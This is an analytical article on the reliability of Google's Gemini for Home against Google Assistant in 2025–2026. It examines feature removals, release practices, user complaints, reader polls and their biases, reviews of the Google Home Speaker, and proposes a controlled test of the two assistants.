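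A household with devices from several brands could therefore get a poor answer from Assistant and blame Gemini. This probably doesn't explain the sweet potato case, because the user said the devices were Google's. Grush also advises Sonos owners to wait for official support, because switching the home to Gemini can completely break Sonos-specific commands.

### What the subscription adds

Google Home Premium cost $10 a month for the Standard plan and $20 for Advanced in the United States in October 2025. Google also includes Standard with its AI Pro subscription and Advanced with AI Ultra, so some people have Home Premium without having bought it for their home.

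The Standard plan includes Gemini Live, tools that write automations, and 30 days of recorded camera events. The Advanced plan includes spoken camera searches, Home Brief, and written descriptions of what the cameras saw. It keeps 60 days of events and ten days of continuous video.

Neither plan promises better alarms or more accurate answers to basic questions. A subscriber could ask about the sweet potato in Gemini Live, which might answer correctly if only the ordinary assistant was at fault, but nobody should have to pay for that. In November Google announced a faster Live with more natural conversation, and Diaz (2026) pointed out in *Got ideas?* that only subscribers would get it.

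Kellen said that upgrade also let Live handle "all your daily actions", including timers and lights. Before then, the paid conversation mode apparently could not do everything the free assistant could. Google was still rolling out the improved version at the end of November.

### Did Google weaken Assistant on purpose?

One Reddit user quoted by Steele suspected that Google had "intentionally nerfed" Assistant so that people would switch. Another wrote more cautiously that Google had removed resources from Assistant "for whatever reason".

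The second claim has good support. Google announced the first removals in January 2024, and Android Authority reported that Assistant would reject the affected commands as unsupported from 26 February. Search Engine Land's *The list of features being removed from Google Assistant* adds that Google laid off hundreds of people who worked on Assistant at about the same time. A product may well get worse unintentionally when far fewer people maintain it.

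In *Changes we're making to Google Assistant*, Dukellis (2024), then the vice president in charge of Assistant, wrote that Google was dropping "underutilized" features to concentrate on quality and reliability. This is a normal reason to remove features, but Google published no figures on how many people used them. It later rebuilt at least two of the removed features, which suggests they were worth having, though a language model may also have made them cheaper to provide.

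The timing of the first round doesn't fit the theory very well. Google did not announce Gemini for Home until August 2025, so people with smart speakers could not yet switch to it in early 2024. Google was already planning to add Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to Assistant, and may have been making room for it. But breaking speakers 19 months before offering the replacement would have been an odd way to promote it, especially since customers could buy Amazon speakers instead.

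The second round of removals fits better. Android Authority's *Google is stripping away more Assistant features from Nest and Android devices* reported it in March 2025, a week after Google said that Gemini would replace Assistant. On its help page, Google gave the same reasons as before, quality and reliability. TechRadar interpreted the removals as Google phasing out Assistant to make room for Gemini. On that reading, Google meant to retire the features, but not necessarily to annoy people into switching.

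The theory's stronger claim is that Google also damaged the features it left in place, but the evidence for this is mostly people's impressions. In the forum post *A new chapter for Google Home & Nest*, Kattukaran, Google's head of home products, admitted "we haven't always gotten it right". One user replied that Assistant was becoming less effective by the day. This user had been waiting eagerly for Gemini but ordered an Amazon Alexa display when it didn't arrive, so any attempt by Google to push them towards Gemini failed.

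Grush's JBL speaker is somewhat better evidence, because Grush noticed the change on one device after switching the household. But the speaker still ran Assistant in a Gemini home, so its decline is weak evidence about homes that never switched. The August alarm fault affected both assistants, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to make Gemini look good.

Neglect could explain almost everything these users describe. Google had decided to replace Assistant, so it had little reason to keep improving it. Proving deliberate sabotage would require internal documents or testimony from Google's staff. Repeating the same commands over several years on a speaker that hadn't been switched to Gemini could show whether Assistant had become less accurate, but not why.

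## How Google releases fixes and responds to complaints

Google can change much of Gemini for Home without anyone installing anything, because the language model runs on Google's servers. Other fixes need a new version of the phone app or new software on the device, and some depend on another company. Google lists all these changes together in its release notes, so readers can easily miss the difference.

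### How a fix reaches a home

| Where the change happens | What the household needs | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's servers | Nothing to install, but Google may start with some users or languages | Faster device commands in April |
| The Google Home app | A recent version, sometimes only on iPhone or only on Android | August's fix for blurry live video on Android |
| The speaker, display or camera | New software on that model | July's stability fixes for three wired Nest cameras |
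| Another company's service | Usually nothing, though an expired account link needs renewing | Apple Music's return in May |

Google usually gives a version number for changes to the app, such as 4.18 for the 8 June update. But it warns that even people with the latest version may have to wait for some features. This is probably because a new version can arrive with a feature switched off, which Google then turns on for one group of users at a time. Google rarely gives version numbers for changes to the voice assistant, which suggests that it makes most of them on its servers.

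Companies release software gradually so that they can stop if something goes wrong. Google said it was sending out July's camera software in stages "to ensure optimal system stability", according to the notes that Droid Life reprinted. But gradual release means that people read about a fix before they have it, and Google doesn't explain in its notes how speaker owners can tell whether a change on the servers has reached them.

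Two households can therefore get different results from the same command on the same day. On 28 April, for example, Google made device commands faster in English, French and Spanish, with other languages to follow. An English-speaking household could have had quicker lights that week than a German-speaking one with the same speaker and bulbs. Results can also depend on the age of the speaker, whether the household has a paid subscription and whether it is in one of Google's test programmes.

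Google usually adds an entry to the notes when a release begins. The upgrade to Gemini 3.1 was an exception, because Google wrote on 5 May that it had already reached everyone. The improved Gemini Live was released in the more usual way. Google promoted faster Gemini performance on 17 November in a post by Alexander (2026), *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*. Eight days later, Keverenge reported that the new Live was only beginning to reach subscribers and that the rollout would take weeks.

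Urgent fixes don't have to wait for the next release notes. In August, Google announced on Reddit that it had fixed the problems that made lights turn on by themselves and kept people from setting alarms by voice.

### Release notes written with Gemini's help

Google says at the top of its release notes that it produces them "with the help of Gemini" and that they "may require updates or corrections". It doesn't explain how much Gemini writes or who checks the result. The warning is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of a single entry, though a person may well review every line.

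The notes contain some small mistakes that a human writer could have made. The 31 March entry lists changes to lights, ovens and thermostats under the heading "Languages & Family". On 27 May, Google referred to "the 19 countries and languages" it had reached, which could lead a reader to think Gemini supported 19 languages, when it supported about half that many.

Vague wording is a bigger problem for anyone trying to find out what Google fixed. In September, Google promised "quality and reliability improvements" to the command that makes a lost phone ring. Schoon (2026) welcomed this in *Google Home update rolling out with better 'Find My Phone' voice commands* but could not tell what was changing. Someone whose phone had failed to ring in August could not have known whether Google had found that fault or a different one.

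Google posted the 30 September notes in the middle of the night and then withdrew them, according to Kellen, who had saved a copy and published it before noon in New York. By 5 p.m. Oberoi was linking to the notes on Google's own page, and Schoon's report followed half an hour later. Google had therefore taken the notes down for only a matter of hours and was still going ahead with the update. It may have published them too early.

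Oberoi's report covers five of the six voice changes in Kellen's copy. It omits the change that made Gemini treat typed commands in routines like spoken ones, which matters a good deal to people with broken automations. Oberoi left out some other items too, so the omission is weak evidence that Google dropped the change. Still, a withdrawn draft is a slightly less reliable source than a published list, so people who rely on typed commands should test them.

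### Reporting a fault to Google

Since 11 May, Google has shown thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on smart displays after most voice interactions, so users can give feedback with one tap. Most speakers have no screen, however, and someone who asks for the lights from across the room is unlikely to walk over to a display to rate the result.

The buttons are also badly suited to alarms because they appear after the command, when Gemini has only confirmed that the alarm is set. If a 7 a.m. alarm makes no sound, the user finds out the next morning, and any thumbs-up from the night before still counts as a success. When a lamp doesn't respond, the user can press thumbs-down right away, but that doesn't identify the cause, because the user doesn't know whether Gemini misheard the command, chose the wrong lamp or lost its connection to the right one.

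Google has added ways to report faults in more detail. In February it let people press and hold an automation in the app, choose from a list of problems and describe what happened, so Google at least knows which automation failed. In April it began collecting more diagnostic information with reports from the app, and in November, as Keverenge reported, it made spoken feedback easier to edit before sending.

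Camera owners can rate Gemini's descriptions of events and can also choose to send Google video clips, which may show the inside of their homes. Google says it can use these clips to improve the product and train its AI models.

Google Home Vitals, which Google launched on 28 April, lets device makers look for faults in their own connections. If a company's lamps occasionally fail to respond, the company can see the errors across many homes, which a single owner can't, and may notice that they began on the day it changed its own software.

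The maker then has to fix the problem, and it may not want to if it has stopped selling the lamp. The dashboard is for developers, so shoppers can't use it to compare brands. It also does little to help when Gemini misunderstands a command, because the connection still works when Gemini turns on the wrong lamp.

On the same day, Google gave users a smaller tool. When a device appears offline because the link to its maker's account has expired, the app now offers to renew the link. Before that, users could easily have blamed the new assistant for the problem.

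### What Kattukaran promised

Google's best-known apology predates Gemini for Home. Complaints about Google's home devices reached a record level in July 2025, according to Android Authority's *Forget Gemini, Google Home users just want the basics to work again* (2025). On 23 July, Kattukaran, Google's head of home products, responded on X to feedback about Google Assistant's reliability. "I sincerely apologize for what you're experiencing and feeling," he wrote (reprinted in Android Authority, 2025).

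Kattukaran said Google had been working on "major improvements" for some time. He promised a long-term solution with better reliability, and "more to share in the fall". Tom's Guide's *Google apologizes and promises 'major improvements' in response to Home speaker debacle* described the apology as welcome but a little vague.

Kattukaran had committed Google only to providing more information by the autumn, but other reports made the promise sound firmer. Android Authority's *Frustrated with Google Home?* (2025) summarised it as major improvements by the autumn, and by November the site was describing a promised autumn update that would resolve the problems. Google did provide more information, and it also began releasing Gemini for Home in October. However, this was an unfinished replacement that people were invited to test, rather than the repair to their existing assistant that they had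 read about.

In October 2025, Kattukaran wrote in *A new chapter for Google Home & Nest* that Google was "committed to earning back your trust". He presented early access as a way for people to try the new features and keep sending feedback while Google worked "to perfect the experience". This was more candid than an ordinary launch announcement, though Google was also asking customers to help test a product many of them needed every morning.

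A month later, Android Authority found Reddit users still reporting wrong playlists, items on the wrong shopping list and alarms in the wrong rooms. Gemini had reached few homes by then, so many of these people were probably still using Google Assistant. One of those who did comment on Gemini said they didn't want "a gimmick".

By 2026, Kattukaran was mostly announcing specific releases. He said the March update should make timers, alarms, reminders and lists more dependable, according to *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*. On 27 May he promised a home that was "significantly more capable, fast, and natural", in a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Google releases new updates to Gemini for Home* (2026). These announcements are easier to check than the July promise because they include lists of changes.

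### Are the updates too slow?

Google published 15 dated update entries between 12 January and 8 June 2026 and at least 12 more by 25 November, an average of one every 12 days. That frequency doesn't support TechRadar's conclusion on 21 August that Google was releasing updates at "too slow a pace". TechRadar also concluded that users were starting to lose trust.

Google published an entry about once a week from the end of March until 11 May, and has published one about every two weeks since June. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) describes the same two-week pace. TechRadar was therefore writing after a slowdown, but fortnightly updates are still frequent for a product that controls people's locks and heating.

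Some entries did little for households with faulty speakers. The three in January and February concerned the app, including its automation editor, and the 7 April entry offered the voice assistant to more countries but fixed nothing in it. Later releases contained more maintenance. Kellen (2026) noted in *Google Home Gets 15+ Major Improvements* that most of the changes on 16 September were not new features. Sattelberg (2026) called October's fixes for Gemini commands "much-needed" in *Google Home update rolling out with improved Favorites*.

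Coverage of the August update was divided. 9to5Google's *Google Home update lets you set light color temperature* described a "steady stream" of updates, while ChannelNews' *Google's Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* emphasised that longstanding problems remained. Both can be right, but how long a particular fault lasts is a more useful measure, and this varies enormously.

Google can act quickly when a working feature suddenly breaks for many people. It fixed both the fault that made lights switch themselves on and October's colour fault within about a day. Sudden faults are relatively easy to trace because engineers can look at what has just changed, and they may be able to undo the change.

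Old faults take much longer to fix. In its November 2025 article, Android Authority quoted someone who asked for the same bedtime playlist every night and sometimes had to repeat the command six times. Typing the exact name into an automation did not help. Google announced better recognition of personal playlists in April 2026, worked on Spotify requests in August and, at the end of September, changed how Gemini handles typed commands. If the September change fixed this person's problem, they waited almost 11 months.

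Missing features have also taken months. A forum user called Aaroneus replied to Kattukaran's October post with a list of basic things Google Home could not do. Google has since addressed at least three of them:

- People could not delete Google's ready-made routines. Google allowed this on 17 February, and wrote that it had heard their feedback.
- Lights did not fade in properly. On 17 March Google added a wake-up effect for smart bulbs to its automation editor.
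- Google Home could not shuffle YouTube playlists. Google announced improvements to shuffling in late June.

Google thus took between four and nine months from the October post to release fixes, although Aaroneus said some of the problems had existed for years. That is a reasonable time for adding features to a large product, but a long time to wait for a reliable alarm. TechRadar's criticism is much stronger if it refers to such basic faults.

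### Why Google keeps announcing similar improvements

The following counts include every known entry in which Google said it had improved or fixed how the voice assistant handles a subject. One entry can count towards all three subjects, but a sample command alone does not count. The later totals are minimums.

| Subject | 12 January to 8 June (15 entries) | 23 June to 25 November (12 entries) | Total |
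|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms or timers | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Device control | 8 | 5 | 13 |

What to count in each total is a matter of judgement. On 13 April, Google wrote that Gemini was better at choosing the right action, "whether controlling a device, playing media, or setting an alarm". Excluding that broad claim would lower the totals for alarms and device control by one each. The music total includes the return of Apple Music and the end of the Spotify outage, neither of which required Gemini to improve.

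By 20 August, Google had announced improvements to alarms or timers in eight entries. If each had halved the number of failures, only 1 in 256 would have remained, and an alarm that used to fail once a week would have failed about once every five years. Alarms were still unreliable for one Reddit user cited by TechRadar, so the improvements were presumably much narrower, or new faults were replacing old ones. At least one of the eight, announced on 28 April, concerned only speed.

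Some of the repeated fixes address separate problems. An alarm set with a.m. and p.m. confused and an alarm with its volume at zero can both leave someone asleep, but they need different fixes. Google may also improve a function in stages, as it did with faster device commands in different languages. A second announcement can then mean that the first change worked well enough to extend.

Partial fixes are another explanation, and the most likely one for the similar promises about personal playlists in April and August.

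New features also bring new faults. Google launched Continued Conversation in April and was adjusting how it handled background speech a week later. In June, Google made conversations easier to end with "Stop" or "No thanks", as McNeal reported. In July, it stopped Gemini from asking people to verify their voices partway through a conversation, according to Android Authority (2026). Each change was sensible, but a household that only wanted to turn off the lights didn't need the feature or its fixes.

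Google's notes rarely make clear which of these explanations applies. Many software projects number each fault, so users can see whether engineers have fixed it, reopened it or found a new one with the same symptoms. The release notes for Gemini for Home don't include such numbers. A person whose alarm failed in May and again in August may not be able to tell from the notes whether the same fault caused both failures.

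## How widespread the problems are

Most people who read about the August complaints will have seen one of three articles, none of which gives the number of households that had trouble. TechRadar relied on three Reddit users, who complained of unreliable alarms and thermostat automations, and of a question about sweet potatoes that went unanswered. It also wrote of "rising reports" of poor performance but gave no earlier count for comparison.

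T3 then wrote that "many users" were unhappy, without naming or counting any of them. It added one complaint, about turning off lights, that TechRadar had not mentioned. On 4 September ChannelNews referred in general terms to Reddit and the Google Home community. Its list of problems (alarms, automations, device controls and basic questions) closely matches the complaints in the two earlier articles. ChannelNews may have read the forums itself, but the three articles should not be treated as three independent findings.

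The complaints are still good evidence that the faults were real, because they are specific and Google had been announcing repairs to the same functions for months. But they can't show how common unreliable alarms were.

### Google's own figures

In June 2026 Kattukaran emailed customers that "over 3.5 million of you" had opted in to early access, as Li (2026) reported in *Google*. If one in 1,000 of them had an unreliable alarm, that would be 3,500 people, enough to fill a Reddit forum with complaints, and one in ten would be 350,000. Three unhappy comments would be unsurprising at either rate.

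The 3.5 million figure refers to people who signed up, some of whom may since have unplugged their speakers. Droid Life's *Following Initial Success, Gemini for Home Rollout Expands* quotes an earlier figure of "millions of households", from when the assistant was available only in the United States. We can't tell from these two figures how fast the number of users grew, because the earlier one counts households and the later one seems to count people.

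Kattukaran also wrote that feedback had led to more than 2,500 bug fixes. That is about 11 a day since the rollout began, far more than Google describes in its release notes. The total is evidence of a lot of work, but it does not show whether the product was good or very faulty to begin with, or how many faults remained.

Google has not published an error rate or a satisfaction figure for the voice assistant. Kattukaran claimed in March that error rates had fallen but gave no numbers. Google's promise in May of fewer false refusals, reprinted by The Tech Outlook, also included none. Google presumably measures errors, since Kattukaran could not otherwise have known that they were falling. Xiaomi published how often its users corrected its assistant, so a company can release this kind of figure.

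### What the reader polls can show

The only percentages come from reader polls by the phone-news site Android Authority. The largest poll, from July 2025, drew nearly 10,000 voters (Android Authority, *Survey*, 2025). Of these, 55% reported frequent glitches and failed commands, 16.5% considered their devices nearly unusable, 19.8% had minor issues, and 4% had stopped using their devices. The remaining 5% or so gave other answers.

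Those readers were rating Google Assistant, because Gemini did not reach anyone's speakers until three months later. ChannelNews described some users who remembered Assistant performing tasks reliably, and they may well have been right about their own homes. But many people were already having trouble with Assistant before they switched, so a fault reported in the August 2026 complaints about Gemini was not necessarily new.

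Android Authority's headline referred to "7 in 10 Google Home users", but the site had polled only its own readers who chose to vote. It also ran the poll days after covering a Reddit thread full of complaints, when readers with faulty speakers had a particular reason to take part.

This kind of self-selection can greatly distort a poll's result. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 users had serious trouble, and 10% of them voted, compared with 1% of everyone else. The poll would get 20 votes from people with serious trouble and eight from the rest, so the result would be 71% when the true figure was 20%. These figures are invented, and the real bias may have been much smaller. More votes would not have removed the bias, because they would have come from the same kinds of people.

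Android Authority's *Survey shows how many of you are still holding out hope* (2025) acknowledges part of this problem, noting that annoyed people are the most likely to vent online. In its October 2025 poll, almost 62% of respondents still hoped Google would fix its smart home products, and a little over 20% had left or were ready to. This doesn't contradict the July result, since people can have unreliable speakers and still hope for better ones.

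On 3 November 2025 Android Authority asked, "How reliable is your Google Home experience right now?" in a poll that drew 3,166 votes. Few of the voters can have been rating Gemini, because Android Authority's *Survey reveals Google Home's Gemini rollout misses the mark* (2025) reported less than two weeks later that 88% of more than 1,550 voters in another poll had not received it.

That article's second poll is more useful because its 259 voters did have Gemini on their speakers. Of these, 28% thought it was much better than Assistant, 36% found it acceptable but in need of some fixes, and 36% thought it was worse. Nearly two-thirds therefore considered Gemini at least acceptable, a milder result than the headline suggested. Even a random sample of 259 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and these voters were volunteers who had signed up early for an unfinished product.

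A later poll was much less favourable. Walker (2026), in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders*, reported these answers from more than 1,300 readers in October:

| View of Gemini as a replacement for Assistant | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| A downgrade | 42% |
| A mixed bag | 20.9% |
| Good at AI tasks but struggles with basic commands | 16.3% |
| An improvement | 13% |
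| Have not used it as their assistant | 7.8% |

The October poll did not specify a platform, and it came soon after Google began removing Assistant from phones, so it does not establish that opinion of Gemini for Home had collapsed within a year. Walker complained mainly about using Gemini in the car, and one of the readers quoted could not get it to call their mother. The totals do not show how many voters had a smart speaker in mind. The 16.3% who thought Gemini was good at AI tasks but poor at basic commands described the same pattern as the August complaints, though some of them may have noticed it only on their phones.

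Some poll voters don't use the products. Grush's December article included a poll about people's plans for their smart homes after Assistant. The most popular answer was "I don't use Google smart home devices," with 34% of the 29 votes cast at the time.

### Reviews of the new speaker

Professional reviewers have tested the assistant themselves, many of them in the summer of 2026 on the Google Home Speaker, a new $99 model that Google designed for Gemini. Their verdicts on the assistant varied widely.

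Android Central's *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker for the AI* gives approximate response times. Requests to control lights, check cameras or get the weather generally took about one second. Adding bananas to a grocery list took five to ten seconds, and setting a timer often took 20 to 25 seconds. Restarting the speaker didn't help. The reviewer thought the delay was almost certainly a bug and wrote that Google knew about it.

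On that one speaker, Gemini would have seemed fast to someone who mostly controlled lights and almost useless to someone who mostly set cooking timers. The reviewer still listed "Gemini actually works (unlike Assistant)" among the speaker's advantages, and especially liked being able to ask it to turn off every light except the one in the bedroom. But they had used the features for only about a week and did not report how many commands succeeded or failed.

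Tom's Guide's *Google Home Speaker review* includes a test that is harder to score. The reviewer asked whether France had won that day, and Gemini replied that France had not played, although France had just beaten Iraq in the World Cup. When the reviewer asked whether it was sure, Gemini corrected itself and summarised the match. A strict test would count this as a failure, since most people would have believed the first answer, but a more generous one might count the whole conversation as a success.

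Gemini did save a recipe for the same reviewer, but did not tell them where. They found it in Google Keep. A simple count could mislead here too, because the command worked but a less persistent user might have thought it had failed.

Other reviewers disagreed about whether Gemini was an improvement. HotHardware's *Google Home Speaker (2026) Review* called it "a big upgrade over Google Assistant" but warned that it could still invent facts. Aly (2026), in *Google Home Speaker (2026) review*, praised its "rewarding voice controls". But Pero (2026), in *Google Home Speaker Review*, found Gemini for Home "still deflating" on otherwise solid hardware, and Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* said the assistant could be "infuriatingly obtuse". BGR's *Google Home Speaker Review* used "Solid, Dependable, And Slow" in its headline.

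Overall review scores are not much help either in judging how widespread the problems are. Engadget's *Google Home Speaker review* gave the product 8 out of 10 while listing the recently buggy Google Home platform as a drawback. The score also covered the speaker's sound and design, and T3's *Google Home Speaker review* rated sound as its best feature. A reviewer can reasonably recommend a speaker for its sound without trusting it to handle alarms.

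These reviews may also be too favourable, or at least unrepresentative, for people with older speakers. Android Central's reviewer found the new speaker much faster than most of the other Google speakers in the house. About half of those other speakers seemed to ignore commands half the time.

Long-term accounts avoid some of the problems of a one-week review, but they don't always make clear which assistant was at fault. Android Authority's *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable* (2026) lists failures from February in unusual detail. The command "Turn off all the lights" left one or two on, and "Baileys" became "babies" on the shopping list. A request for a calendar event at noon the next day sometimes produced one called "tomorrow noon".

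The article lists many mistakes made by Google Assistant, which readers could easily attribute to Gemini. The writer lived in France, which did not get the Gemini assistant until April. Their speakers had Gemini's new voice, but the answers still came from Google Assistant. The writer also criticised Gemini, but largely based on other people's reports.

### The shift in opinion in November

By late November 2026, some users were much happier. The Reddit user in Steele's article who had planned how to go back to Assistant was impressed by how quickly Gemini turned lights on and off. Another user's four Google Home Speakers and about 20 connected devices all worked well.

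A user who had switched the year before offered a more informative comparison, because they had used Gemini when it was worse. They credited that month's speed update with taking their devices "from unusable to usable". Brady Snyder of Android Authority agreed that timers and light controls "suddenly feel snappy". Timer requests had taken up to 25 seconds in Android Central's review, so the improvement was meaningful if other households saw it too.

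Grush reached a similar view after switching a whole household. The experience was "rocky at first", but even old devices such as the original Google Home improved dramatically with the late November updates. Most connected devices carried over without trouble, although one cheap smart plug stopped working. Grush now recommends the switch to people with Google's own speakers.

Most of this praise was about speed, and a faster assistant is not necessarily more accurate or reliable. Steele also found the usual complaints about mistakes and inconsistency in the same discussion.

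Other readers were still very unhappy. Walker quoted one who had replaced voice commands with automations because Gemini was worse at home control. Another wrote that Gemini could not run their routines and took a minute or more to set a reminder. At least one critic was judging mainly by Gemini on a phone and had not yet switched their home to it.

These opposite impressions appeared within days of each other. They differ partly because of where people posted them, and neither group was a fair sample of users. The happy users were replying to someone who had just praised Gemini. The critics were commenting on the news that Google would end Assistant on home devices, which was bound to attract people who wanted to keep it.

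A poll in Steele's article asked readers whether they had noticed an improvement in Gemini for Home. By the next day it had 64 votes, and Walker's article showed that 48% had chosen "Yes, it's gotten better" and 27% "No, it's as bad as ever". Another 5% said they had always been happy with it, and 20% said they had not switched from Assistant.

Among the 51 voters who had switched, about 61% had noticed an improvement. That is encouraging, but even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The poll also measured change, not reliability. Someone whose alarm used to fail every other day and now fails once a week could truthfully vote that Gemini had improved.

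Both groups may also have described their own homes accurately. Suppose every household gives ten commands a day and 2% of all commands fail. If the failures were spread evenly, each household would have one or two a week. But if they all happened in a tenth of households, those homes would have about 14 a week and the others none. One household would then call Gemini unusable while its neighbour had no problems. Failures are likely to be spread somewhat unevenly, given how much homes differ.

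### A test that would settle the question

The evidence lacks a direct comparison of Google Assistant and Gemini for Home on the same everyday commands, repeated many times in several homes. Pullen (2017) described an earlier large comparison, in which the marketing agency 360i put 3,000 questions to Google Home and Amazon's Alexa, but did not separate general knowledge from personal requests. Pullen noted that results for music or home control depend heavily on the products and services a person has connected. A new test should therefore report lights, alarms, music, automations and questions separately.

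Google doesn't let users switch back to Assistant, so testers can't alternate between the two assistants on one speaker. They could instead run the full list of commands in ten homes that still use Assistant, switch five of those homes, chosen at random, to Gemini, and then repeat the list in all ten. The five homes that stayed on Assistant would show whether something else had changed in the meantime, such as the August alarm fault that affected both assistants.

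Recorded commands in several voices would ensure that both assistants heard the same words. For each command, the testers would need to check for themselves, without relying on the spoken confirmation, whether the right device changed, whether anything else changed and how long it took. They would have to repeat commands on different days to catch responses that vary.

A test needs many trials because the success rates of a good assistant and an annoying one differ by only a few percentage points. Distinguishing 95% from 98% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 600 commands for each assistant. Five homes could provide these if each ran 40 commands three times. In practice the testers would want more than 600, and adding homes would help more than repeating commands in the same ones, because a bad connection in one home could spoil many of its results at once.

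Alarms would need a larger test of their own. If 100 alarms in a row worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. About 300 in a row would have to work to be fairly sure that the rate was below 1%. One person setting one alarm a day would need ten months to test that many, but ten speakers with three alarms each a day could do it in ten days.

Such a test would measure how often commands fail, but not how many of Google's customers are affected. That would require a survey of a random sample of owners, including those who never post on Reddit or read technology news. Google could do this most easily because it can contact its customers directly, but people might trust the results more if an outside organisation ran the survey and published the questions.

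Google will retire Assistant on home devices in August 2027, which leaves little time for the comparison. The version available until then may not be the one people miss. In November 2025, Android Authority quoted a Reddit user who wanted the old assistant back, but "Not the Google Assistant of the past year."
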